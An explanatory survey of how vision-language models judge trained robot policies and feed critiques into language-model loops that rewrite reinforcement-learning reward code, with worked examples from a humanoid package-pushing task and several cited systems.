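# Using vision-language models as feedback for automated reward design in reinforcement learning

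## Why is it hard to write a reward, and why add a model that can see?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers have used it to train four-legged robots to cross rough ground and robot hands to manipulate objects. Somebody has to write the function that calculates the reward, and a small mistake in it can produce an agent that collects plenty of reward for the wrong behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, the models behind chatbots, to do much of this writing. The model proposes reward functions as short programs, a computer trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best of them. Newer systems add a vision-language model, which watches the trained agents and describes what went wrong.

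### A humanoid, a package and a reward

Suppose a simulated humanoid robot has to push a package to a marked spot, gently. The simulator is the environment. At every time step the agent observes the state of the environment (the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, the positions of its hands, where the package is and where it should go) and chooses an action, here a set of target positions for the joints. The simulator then computes the next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes is its policy, and one recorded run of a policy is a rollout. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards r along a rollout, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

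```
G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …
```

The simplest reward for the package is 1 when it lies within 10 centimetres of the target and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is sparse. It states the goal of delivery exactly, but an agent can hardly learn from it: an untrained humanoid falls over long before the package reaches the spot, and every failed attempt earns the same zero. Designers therefore write dense rewards, which change from step to step and give partial credit for progress. *HumanoidBench* (2024), a collection of simulated tasks for a humanoid with two dexterous hands, includes a package task with this hand-written reward:

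```
reward = − 3 · (distance from package to target)
         − 0.1 · (distance from left hand to package
                  + distance from right hand to package)
         + stable + height + 1000 · success
```

The term "stable" lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the robot stands upright with little effort. "Height" is the package's height in metres, capped at 1. "Success" becomes 1 when the package comes within 0.1 metres of the target, which also ends the episode.

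The formula has no term for gentleness, and *HumanoidBench*'s stated objective is only to move the box. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) introduced the gentle push in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, where they wrote an instruction for the task because the benchmark had none. Under the benchmark's formula, faster delivery earns more. In the version of the task that Lee and colleagues used, the box starts about two metres from the target, so the distance term subtracts about 6 points at every step until delivery. A well-aimed throw ends that loss sooner than a careful push and earns a little extra for height.

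### The reward and the goal behind it

In the package task, it is easy to confuse the reward that the agent maximises with the measure by which the designer judges the result. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated the two in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* and called the designer's measure the fitness function. They were interested in animals, where evolution fills the designer's role, and they used a toy example to show that the best reward for a learner need not resemble the fitness function.

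In the example, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each time step it is not hungry. Drinking does not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured the fitness that a learning agent built up over 75,000 steps. The obvious choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very poorly. The best reward penalised hunger with thirst (−0.05) more than hunger alone (−0.01), so the agent gained by drinking. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one had a penalty for thirst like this. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent ate too rarely.

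Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adapted this distinction to rewards written as code. With an expectation added, as in the 2009 definition, the reward design problem is:

```
R* = arg max  E[ F(π_R) ]        where  π_R = A_M(R)
      R ∈ ℛ
```

M is the environment, consisting of its states, its actions and the rule that takes one state to the next. ℛ is the set of candidate reward functions, here programs that compute a number from the simulator's variables, and R is one of them. A_M is the learning algorithm, which trains on R in M and returns the policy π_R. F is the fitness, a single number for how well that policy does the task. E is an average over randomness, such as in the starting positions and the training run. "Arg max" selects R*, the reward function whose trained policy has the highest average fitness.

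Training never uses F directly. The designer can only submit a policy and see its score, so testing each guess at R requires a full training run, and the score doesn't show how to change the code. Lee and colleagues keep this structure but replace F with a score S(π, I) that also depends on a written instruction I. In the package example, F is the 10-centimetre check, while S rates how closely the humanoid's behaviour matches the request for a gentle push. Much of the difficulty discussed below comes from the difference between these two measures.

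### How experts do it by hand

Human designers mostly guess a reward function, train an agent on it, look at the result and guess again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. To study how trial and error affects rewards, the researchers returned to the grid with food and water, where the true score is the number of time steps without hunger.

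They began with a computational experiment on 5,196 reward functions. For each one they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a classic algorithm that estimates the future return of every action in every state, and they ranked the rewards by the true score. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost unrelated. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rank correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. One reward function produced an average total score between 5,000 and 20,000 at the higher discount factor, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at the lower one. Changing the algorithm itself had a similar effect on 107 rewards that people had written. Of six pairs of algorithms, only one had a correlation above 0.13, at 0.25.

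A reward tuned with one algorithm can work well with that algorithm but badly with another. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

They then gave the same task to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, all but one of them students, from advanced undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Each had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, with a $10 bonus for placing in the top ten. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% shaped the reward with partial credit, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain sparse one. 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, because for at least one placement of food and water, the best policy under that reward performed worse at the task than the best possible policy. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and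 settled on one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted.

The 53% figure is more reliable than the overfitting figure. A participant counted as overfitting if any discarded reward beat the final one by a set margin under any one of three standard algorithms, so each participant had several chances to be counted. Both figures come from one small grid, and a reward for a humanoid can go wrong in many more ways.

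The interviews point to a cause. Most participants (83%) ranked the situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, without working out what an agent would do to maximise the total reward. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking for ever, collecting 0.3 again and again and never eating, even though each number looks sensible on its own.

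Someone reading a reward's code can easily miss what behavior it will produce, and how well the reward works depends partly on the learner. The reliable way to test a reward is to train a policy with it and watch what the policy does. People are slow at this, but a computer can run many such tests at once.

### Eureka turns the loop into a search

Ma and colleagues built Eureka on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. One iteration runs as follows.

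1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the source code that defines the environment's variables, without any existing reward. It writes 16 candidate rewards as Python functions. The prompt asks for each function to return its components separately as well as their total, for instance one value for distance and another for rotation.
2. A fast simulator on graphics processors trains a policy on each candidate that runs without error. Some candidates crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 worked.
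3. Eureka measures the fitness F of each trained policy and keeps the candidate with the highest score.
4. A script writes a "reward reflection", a text that lists the value of every component, and of F, at intervals during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the best candidate with its reflection and writes 16 new versions. It may change a coefficient, replace the mathematical form of a term or add a new term.

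Eureka runs its search for five iterations and starts afresh five times, training up to 400 policies for one task. The rewards it found outperformed the hand-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

The reflection is included because F alone does not show which part of the code to change. A 20% success rate could mean that the distance term is too weak or that the balance term outweighs everything else. The curves of the individual components help distinguish these cases by showing which terms the learner increased and which stayed flat. When Ma and colleagues removed the component values and left only F, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%. Generating 32 candidates at once also did worse than generating 16 and then revising the best one to produce another 16, so the benefit of revision does not come only from trying more candidates.

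This loop is now called iterative reward design, and it has a benchmark. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 such methods into one framework, BIRD, and shows one iteration from a run of Eureka in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight candidate reward functions, and all passed the check for coding errors. The policy trained with the best one pressed the button 89% of the time, while the policy trained with the worst never pressed it.

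Eureka trains every candidate reward with the same algorithm and settings, so the results of Booth and colleagues suggest that the reward it selects works best for that learner, but perhaps not for another. Its search is also supervised, because it chooses among candidates using the benchmark score, the environment's own measure of success. Anything that score leaves out has no influence on which reward Eureka selects.

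### What the numbers leave out

Suppose one humanoid policy walks up behind the package and pushes it slowly to the target with both hands, while another picks it up and throws it there. Both end with the package on the target, so F is the same. In the reflection, the distance to the target falls and the success term appears for both policies, and the balance term stays high as long as the thrower stays on its feet. Lee and colleagues report that Eureka did produce a throwing humanoid on this task, and they attribute it to feedback in which different failures look numerically identical. The success check in their version of the task compares only the horizontal positions of the package and target, so a package still in the air above the target would pass.

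A numerical reward could distinguish a throw from a push, because the simulator tracks the package's speed at every step and the reward could include a term for it. But the reflection contains only the components that the language model wrote, and a component for gentleness appears only if the model predicted that gentleness might fail. Even a well-chosen component would not be enough, because F still determines which candidate is selected. A candidate that pushes gently and succeeds 80% of the time loses to one that throws and succeeds 90% of the time.

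Ma and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the task score may not match what people want, and that open-ended tasks may have no score at all. To address this, they used human feedback. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid learn to run and wrote the reflection by hand, describing the desired behaviour and what to correct. GPT-4 then revised the reward from those notes, which led to a safer and more stable run. Of 20 people who compared videos, a large majority preferred this gait to the one from Eureka's best automatic reward, although it was a little slower. However, the method required a person to watch the rollouts, which is the labour that Eureka was meant to save.

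A vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images or video together with text and answers in text, can take over the watching. Current general-purpose models are VLMs, and they can interpret a robot scene well enough to act in it. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without training for the tasks, controlled a robot from visual observations and succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average across 42 simulated tasks. The best specially trained policy in the comparison reached 19.34%, so both failed in most attempts.

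In reward design, the VLM has an easier task because it doesn't have to control anything. It receives the instruction and frames from a rollout, and returns a rating, an explanation or both. The rating can replace the benchmark score, which allows an unsupervised search that runs without using that score. The explanation can serve the same purpose as the human notes did for the runner. For example, "The humanoid throws the package" describes a fault that the reward had no term for. The language model can then add one, such as a penalty on the package's speed or a condition that both hands stay in contact with the package.

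Some faults are hard to see on video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the examples of a robot scratching a patient's arm, where success depends on contact force, and a clumsy gait whose forward speed is hard to judge by eye. It recommends giving the judge these quantities as numbers alongside the pictures.

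## Where in training can a VLM's judgement be used?

A VLM can provide the reward at every time step, label examples from which a smaller network learns a reward, or add hints to an existing reward. Lee and colleagues use the VLM after a policy has finished training, so that a language model can rewrite the reward code based on what the VLM found.

### Similarity as the reward

The most direct approach is to reward the agent for looking like the task description. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CLIP, an image-text model from 2021. CLIP cannot write an answer. It turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a sentence into another vector of the same length, and its training brought matching pictures and captions close together. The method, VLM-RM, uses the cosine of the angle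 between the two vectors as the reward:

```
R(s) = g · v(s) / ( ‖g‖ · ‖v(s)‖ )
```

Here g is the vector for the task sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and v(s) is the vector for a rendered picture of state s. A closer match gives a higher reward. During training, the program stores the agent's observations, runs them through CLIP in batches and passes the rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

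Trained only on reward from a CLIP model, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. A human rater counted a run as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps. The success rate was 64% for hands on hips, and zero for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of runs with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% when the camera angle was improved too. Only the largest of four CLIP models produced any successful kneeling runs.

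These tasks suit the method because a single picture shows whether the humanoid is kneeling, but a picture of a package on its target doesn't show whether the humanoid pushed it or threw it.

### Learning a reward from labels

Newer VLMs can compare two pictures and explain the difference. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used such comparisons to train a small reward network. For robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, their program drew 40 pairs of pictures from the agent's experience every 4,000 steps. The VLM first described both pictures in relation to the goal, then labelled one as better or reported no clear difference. The program discarded pairs without a clear difference. From the rest, the network r learned to assign each picture a number, using the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

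```
P(picture 1 beats picture 0) = exp r(s₁) / ( exp r(s₀) + exp r(s₁) )
```

Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts r until the VLM's recorded choices are as probable as possible. The policy then learns from r. Whenever r changes, the program recalculates the rewards for all stored experience.

On six of seven tasks, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on comparisons taken from the benchmark's hand-written reward. Asking the VLM to compare pictures also worked better on every task than asking it to score them between 0 and 1. In the drawer-opening task, the network trained on scores always gave a reward of zero, probably because the VLM had scored most pictures zero.

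Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, returned to rating single attempts, but with a few verbal grades such as "bad", "average" and "good". They argue that a comparison carries little information, needs twice the input, and can lead the VLM to invent a difference between two equally bad attempts. Ratings have another problem, similar to the zeros in the drawer task. Early in training almost every attempt is bad, so a network can fit most labels by always predicting "bad". Their method, ERL-VLM, therefore puts examples of every grade into each training batch, gives rare grades more weight and uses an error measure less sensitive to wrong labels.

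Given the same number of VLM queries, ERL-VLM outperformed the earlier methods on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks. The gap was widest in ALFRED, a household simulator, where 1,500 queries had to cover 20 tasks. The pairwise method got only about 75 comparisons per task and learned almost nothing. Using four grades worked worse than using two or three.

A reward network of either kind attaches one number to each picture, and for some tasks no set of numbers is right. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, illustrate this with an agent that must keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Each position is an advance on the one before, so no position can have the highest value. Their solution is to train a second network, on the same VLM labels, that compares the current picture with one from k steps earlier:

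```
R = α · R_abs(s_t) + (1 − α) · R_rel(s_t, s_{t−k})

R_rel = +1  if the current picture is better
        −1  if it is worse
         0  if the network is unsure, or if swapping
            the two pictures gives an inconsistent answer
```

R_abs is the familiar reward for a single image. The experiments used α = 0.5 and k = 16. On six simpler control tasks, both the combined reward and the pairwise method of Wang and colleagues reached 100% success. In Minecraft, the combined reward reached 95% success at milking a cow, compared with 50% for the pairwise method and 38% for a hand-written dense reward. At hunting a cow, the hand-written reward reached 58% and the combined reward 52%. These figures come from three training runs per method, with five test episodes for the best saved policy of each, so the small differences mean little.

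### Shaping without changing the goal

When a learned network is the whole reward, wrong labels can change which behaviour earns the most. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, avoid this by keeping the task's own sparse reward and using the VLM only to speed up learning. They train a network on pairwise comparisons as before, then squeeze its output into a range between 0 and 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The result is a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how close state s is to the goal. The agent receives

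```
R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

where R is the sparse reward, a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The extra terms reward the agent for moving to a state with a higher potential and penalise it for moving back. Over a rollout of T steps, nearly all of them cancel:

```
  [γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …
                    + γ^(T−1)·[γ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]
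= γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)
```

With the potential of the final state set to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the rollout started and not on what the agent did. Every policy's return from that starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best even if Φ is badly wrong. A humanoid that keeps walking towards the package and back again loses each bonus when it walks back.

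In a button-pressing task, the VLM labelled only 59.4% of pairs correctly, yet the agent reached the best policy faster than with a hand-written dense reward. Adding a learned reward directly to the sparse one, without the potential formula, interfered with learning on the same task and on two of three kitchen tasks. For opening a drawer and opening a door, the labels were no better than chance and shaping helped only slightly. Because labelling errors mainly slow learning, small VLMs that fit on one graphics card were good enough.

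The guarantee also preserves any faults in R. If R only checks whether the package has arrived, discounting makes an earlier delivery worth more. So if throwing the package delivers it sooner than pushing it, throwing remains the better policy, however the VLM labels the two for gentleness. Potential-based shaping therefore can't add a requirement that R left out, but it is useful when a program can already check the real goal and the agent rarely reaches it.

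### Reviewing finished policies

A VLM's judgement can also replace the benchmark score in Eureka's loop, outside policy training. Each policy then trains on ordinary reward code, and the VLM receives only frames from a few finished rollouts.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested a search of this type called ERA-U, which adds five simple changes to Lee and colleagues' method. In head-to-head comparisons across 21 simulated control tasks, ERA-U ranked above Eureka, even though ERA-U had no access to the benchmark score or the reference reward.

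The protocol of these experiments shows how little the VLM has to look at. A search trains eight candidates in each of five iterations, which makes 40 policies. At one million steps each, the reward code runs 40 million times. The judge receives 20 frames from each of three rollouts per policy:

```
steps to reward:   40 policies × 1,000,000 steps         = 40,000,000
frames to judge:   40 policies × 3 rollouts × 20 frames  =      2,400
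```

That is one frame for about every 16,700 training steps. Chen and colleagues timed several models on a consumer graphics card. CLIP took 0.03 seconds per query, and the fastest VLM that writes answers took 0.2 seconds. At those speeds, running 40 million queries one at a time would take two weeks with CLIP and three months with the VLM, while 2,400 queries would take eight minutes with the VLM. Batching and faster hardware would shorten these times but wouldn't change the number of queries each approach needs.

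This calculation favours the code-rewriting approach, because its 40 million steps produce 40 policies and the search returns only one reward. The other approaches can train a single policy and update its reward along the way. Training for one million steps would then require about a million pictures for CLIP, or between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs at the labelling rates of Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. Rewriting code uses fewer VLM queries but more simulation. On *HumanoidBench*, the searches in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* took an average of about 24 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor. That is practical for a research group, but only because the simulator is fast.

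| | VLM input per million training steps | Form of the reward | What the reward needs during training | How to correct a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity reward | About 1,000,000 pictures | Output of a large network | Pictures | Reword the task, change the rendering or use a larger model |
| Learned reward | 10,000 to 50,000 pairs in the pairwise methods | Small neural network | Pictures | Collect better labels and retrain the network |
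| Potential-based shaping | Batches of labelled pairs | Sparse reward plus a small network | Pictures and a success signal | Collect better labels; change the sparse reward if the goal itself is wrong |
| Rewriting reward code | 60 frames | Short program | Simulator variables | Edit the code and train again |

A reward written as code is easier to correct than a learned reward network. Penalising the throwing humanoid's speed takes one new line of code, and anyone can see what changed. Correcting a learned reward means labelling more throws as bad, and nobody can tell from the network's weights whether it has learned to respond to speed, height or something else in the images. Readable code can still produce bad behaviour, as the participants in Booth and colleagues' study found with rewards they had written themselves. Faults in the code also show up only after a full training run, whereas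 a learned reward can change while the policy is training.

Keeping the VLM out of training also gives the agent fewer chances to exploit the VLM's mistakes. When the reward is a similarity score from the VLM, the learning algorithm spends millions of steps searching for whatever raises that score. If the reward is code and the VLM reviews the trained policies, its errors can enter only through its choice among 40 policies and its comments on them. This process can still favour a policy that merely looks good on video, but it has far fewer attempts at finding one.

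### Where rewriting code is a poor fit

Reward code reads variables, and some objects are hard to describe with only a few. Wang and colleagues point out that reward code for a cloth would have to track many separate points, and that the relevant points can change from one fold to the next. A network that takes images as input avoids this problem, but cloth folding was also the only task where their method fell short of comparisons based on the hand-written reward.

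Real robots can't be retrained quickly either. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that a program can reset a simulator and run many copies of it in parallel, while restoring a real scene takes physical action. At 20 actions per second, 40 million steps would take one robot 23 days of continuous operation, not counting the time needed to reset the scene.

Learned rewards can work with little data. Luu and colleagues recorded people remotely operating a real robot arm, collecting 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks. They trained a reward network on a VLM's ratings of the recordings, then used the learned reward to train a policy on the same recordings, without further practice on the robot. The policy opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for a policy trained with a sparse reward and 23% for one that imitated the demonstrations.

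If the robot has a good simulator, the search can run there, and only the finished policy has to be transferred to the hardware. DrEureka, one of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, extends Eureka this way. It prompts the language model for rewards that produce stable, smooth motion, then varies the simulation's physical properties during training so that the policy can handle differences between the simulator and the real robot.

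## How is a rollout judged and the verdict summarised?

After training, the system must describe each policy's behaviour in words or numbers that a language model can use to revise the reward code. Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA) does this in two stages. A VLM writes a report on each of a few rollouts, and the system then merges the reports into one summary per policy. In other systems, the judge chooses between two policies or writes a critique without a score.

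### Preparing the evidence

For each policy in the package task, RDA records three rollouts of up to 500 steps. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, receives 20 images per query. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the images are evenly spaced, so they are about 25 steps apart in a full-length rollout. At that spacing, they can show a lasting crouch but could miss a brief stumble.

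Some behaviour takes more frames to judge. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models*, Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues (2025) designed rewards for simulated muscle-driven bodies, including a human body with 700 muscles. Their system, MoVLR, gives the judge the whole video. For a comparison method, they supplied only four evenly spaced frames, which can show posture but not the rhythm of a gait.

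*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from Eureka's, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge videos of agents playing a racing game. The evaluation videos last 10 to 30 minutes, but the model receives only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner, at ten frames per second. That is at most 1,800 frames per agent, compared with 60 frames per policy in RDA. The system cuts the video into 15-second clips to keep each query short enough for the model.

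The camera angle matters too. During the work for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a VLM scored clips in which the outcome of the task was out of view. The researchers noticed only when people inspected the clips, and had to render them again. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), a system mainly for teaching simulated robots particular gaits, renders each policy from several views. In the final evaluation, after the search, the judges see the robot from the left, the right and above. The camera follows the robot, which keeps a walking robot in the middle of the picture, so the prompt includes the instruction to "assess travel relative to the floor rather than screen position".

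Some details are too small to judge reliably from images. In one of RDA's tabletop tasks, a robot arm has to plug a charger into a socket, and success means placing it within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the goal. RDA therefore gives the judge the value of every reward component alongside the image for each step. The Gran Turismo system also supplies game data with each frame, and its choices agreed with human judges 74% of the time with both inputs, compared with 63% with video alone.

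As in Eureka's reflection, these components cover only what the reward code measures. ERA-U, the search from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, also gives the judge the simulator's state, which isn't limited to those measurements.

### What the judge does with it

RDA's prompt contains the instruction, a list of subtasks that a VLM derived from it, the reward code, and the images with their step numbers and component values. The judge works through the subtasks in order. It first describes what the robot does, checking for "unnatural or unintended behavior", such as crawling where the instruction calls for walking. It then gives a score and a reason that cites specific reward values. Lee and colleagues define the score as a number from 0 to 1, but their prompt allows only 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0 for failure.

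If one subtask fails, the prompt requires the judge to also give 0 to every later subtask, unless the images or numbers clearly show that the later one succeeded. When performance is poor, the judge also looks for a cause in the reward, such as "One component overshadowing others".

Lee and colleagues published a full report on one rollout of the package task. The written instruction asks the humanoid to walk to the box, place both hands behind it and push it smoothly to the target while staying balanced. The judge's findings were, in shortened form:

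| Subtask | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stand upright | 0.5 | Starts upright but soon sinks into a crouch |
| Walk to the box and get behind it | 1 | Reaches the correct side |
| Place both hands on the rear face | 0.5 | Leans on the box with uneven hand contact |
| Face the destination | 1 | Box and body both move towards the target |
| Push while balanced | 0.5 | Pushes steadily, but in a crouch |
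| Control the force of the push | 0.5 | Slows the box near the target |
| Stop within 0.1 metres of the target | 0.5 | Ends close by, but never registers success |

The average is 4.5 / 7, or 0.64. The benchmark's success check would give this rollout 0, the same score as one in which the humanoid fell over at the start. The report gives credit for the approach and the push and identifies the leaning, which the success check does not measure.

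The numbers in the report need careful interpretation, though. The judge infers weak contact because the hand-contact value never approaches 1. In the revised reward code that Lee and colleagues print, this value depends on how far each hand is from the centre of the box's rear face, not on force. The box is 80 centimetres wide, and two hands placed flat on it, 14 centimetres either side of the centre, would score only about 0.5. If the earlier code used the same formula, as the revision notes suggest, a middling value is little indication of how firmly the robot is pushing. The images of the robot leaning with its torso are better evidence of weak hand contact.

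In the charger task, images and reward values work well together. The arm picked up the charger, carried it to the socket and hovered there until the episode ended. The images showed the hovering, and the reward values suggested why. The component for closeness to the socket had levelled off at about 0.72, and the success bonus stayed at zero. The judge concluded that the policy was already collecting a high reward and had little incentive to push the charger in. This diagnosis gives the language model a specific part of the code to change.

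### Merging the reports into a summary

RDA next combines the reports on all K rollouts of a policy. With J subtasks, the calculation for one candidate is:

```
A_k = { (s_kj, ρ_kj) for j = 1 … J }        report on rollout k

s̄   = (1 / (K·J)) · Σ_k Σ_j s_kj            mean score

p_j = merge( ρ_1j, ρ_2j, …, ρ_Kj )          recurring failures

in subtask j

G   = ( s̄, p_1, p_2, …, p_J )               summary
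```

Here s_kj is the score for subtask j in rollout k, and ρ_kj is the written reason for it. The mean s̄ weights every rollout and every subtask equally. The merging step combines the reasons for each subtask into a short text about failures that recur across rollouts. With three rollouts and seven subtasks, 21 scores are reduced to one number and 21 reasons to seven texts.

RDA keeps the candidate with the highest mean, then gives the language model that candidate's reward code and summary to guide the next revision. In the package example, the main finding was that the humanoid kept pushing with its torso and forearms, without firm contact from both hands.

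An invented example shows why the texts are needed. Suppose the package task has four subtasks, and the judge scores three rollouts from each of two candidates:

| Candidate | Rollout | Reach the package | Put both hands on it | Push it to the target | Stop it there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
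| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each candidate has 9 points out of 12, so both means are 0.75. Candidate A delivers the package every time but always pushes with its torso. Candidate B does everything right twice and falls over beside the package on the third attempt. The merged reasons might read:

- **A:** "In all three rollouts the torso pushes the package and the hands never touch it."
- **B:** "In one of three rollouts the humanoid falls on reaching the package, so the remaining steps never begin."

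A needs a reward for hand contact, perhaps one given for forward movement only while both hands touch the package. B already uses its hands and needs better balance at the end of its approach. A language model given only the two means would have no basis for revising them differently.

The example also shows that early failures lower the mean more than late ones. B loses three points for one fall because all the later subtasks then fail. It would lose only one point if it fell just before the last subtask.

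Three rollouts can also miss a rare fault. If a policy falls in 10% of its attempts, the chance that none of three rollouts includes a fall is 0.9³, or 73%. The summary would then contain nothing about falling, however accurate the judge was.

### Choosing between two policies

The Gran Turismo system uses preferences instead of scores. Each iteration trains five agents, and the judge compares all ten possible pairs (N(N − 1)/2 for N agents).

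For each pair of agents, the VLM receives one 15-second clip of each at a time, along with the game data, and describes and compares what the agents do. The prompt asks it to "Remain as objective as possible" and to include enough detail for someone to evaluate the agents without seeing the video. The prompt also explains that a car is out of bounds if any of its four tyres leaves the racing area, a rule the VLM might not know. After all the clips, a language model reads the combined descriptions and picks the better agent, and it cannot declare a tie. With three minutes of video per agent, one iteration takes 120 clip comparisons and ten final choices.

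Ma and colleagues found it important to show the VLM both clips together. A description with mistakes can still be useful if it conveys which agent drove better. This doesn't hold for absolute scores, because the judge has to apply the same standard to every video.

The system turns the ten choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which Wang and colleagues used to train a reward network. Here each agent i gets a single number b_i, its strength, in place of a picture's reward. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each agent equals the number it actually had:

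```
wins of agent i = Σ_{j ≠ i}  exp(b_i) / ( exp(b_i) + exp(b_j) )
```

Each term in the sum is the probability that agent i beats agent j.

Suppose agents A and B win three comparisons each, C wins two, and D and E win one each. The fitted strengths are about 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1. The model gives A a 73% chance of beating C and an 88% chance of beating D. It gives A and B equal chances against each other, even though the judge preferred one of them when comparing the two.

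When every pair meets exactly once, as here, the model always ranks the agents by their number of wins, so a simple count would select the same agent. The model is more useful when some agents have had more comparisons, or harder opponents, than others. The system also saves all the choices and uses them in later iterations to screen new reward functions before training.

A ranking identifies the best agent but not how to improve it. In the main version of the system, a person watches the winner and writes feedback. In a fully automatic version, a language model summarises the winner's behaviour from the clip descriptions. It is instructed not to call the behaviour good or bad, or to mention the other agent. The summary then replaces the person's comments in the next prompt, which labels the feedback "ground truth", so the reward-writing model can receive a VLM's mistake presented as fact.

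### Written criticism

MoVLR produces one new reward at a time and queries its VLM twice. In the first query, the VLM compares the new video with the best one so far for balance, posture, joint coordination and natural-looking movement, then outputs "first" or "second" with a brief explanation. If the new video wins, its reward becomes the current best.

The second query asks for a critique of the winning video, and the prompt includes the current reward terms and their weights. The VLM has to:

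1. say whether the task succeeded, yes or no;
2. describe the main faults and the movements that may have caused them;
3. suggest reward terms to add, change or give a different weight.

The prompt tells the VLM to ignore fine details until the body can complete the task. It also tells the VLM to describe directions from the body's own point of view, so that "left leg" means the same leg whichever way the camera faces.

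This feedback is closer to a finished revision plan than a score or a preference is. It also requires more of the VLM, which has to recognise a fault, explain it and propose a remedy. A video may show a body leaning backwards without showing whether the cause is a weak posture term or an excessive reward for speed. The critique always concerns the current best video, so a rejected attempt receives no critique, although the next prompt still lists the weights from earlier stages.

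In Soedarmadji and colleagues' system, a VLM (Gemini 2.0 Flash) critiques the video, and a separate coding model (Qwen2.5-Coder) uses the critique to edit the reward without seeing the video. When they gave both jobs to one multimodal model, it often wrote invalid or incomplete code, and the behaviour did not improve over the iterations. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Coder are much weaker than the models of late 2026, and RDA uses GPT-5 for both jobs, so the need to separate them probably came from the limitations of earlier models.

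*VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues, 2025) gives the video model the smaller role of describing what the agent has learned to do. A second model, the critic, uses this description and statistics from the run to look for reasons the reward performed poorly. A third model then rewrites the code. The description is optional, and a person can supply the feedback instead.

VIRAL judges a reward by the success rate of the policy trained with it, compared with either the success rate under the environment's original reward or a threshold set by the user. A mistaken description of a rollout can therefore send the next revision in the wrong direction, but it can't make a failing policy pass. In MoVLR, by contrast, the VLM controls both the selection and the advice. VIRAL's disadvantage is that someone has to write a success test, and a humanoid that throws the package could pass it.

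In ROOT, by Sadikoglu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a critique of at most 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words. The system combines this with the training statistics, the measured performance and the findings on the earlier reward that the new one was derived from. The resulting note records whether the last change had the expected effect and what to try next.

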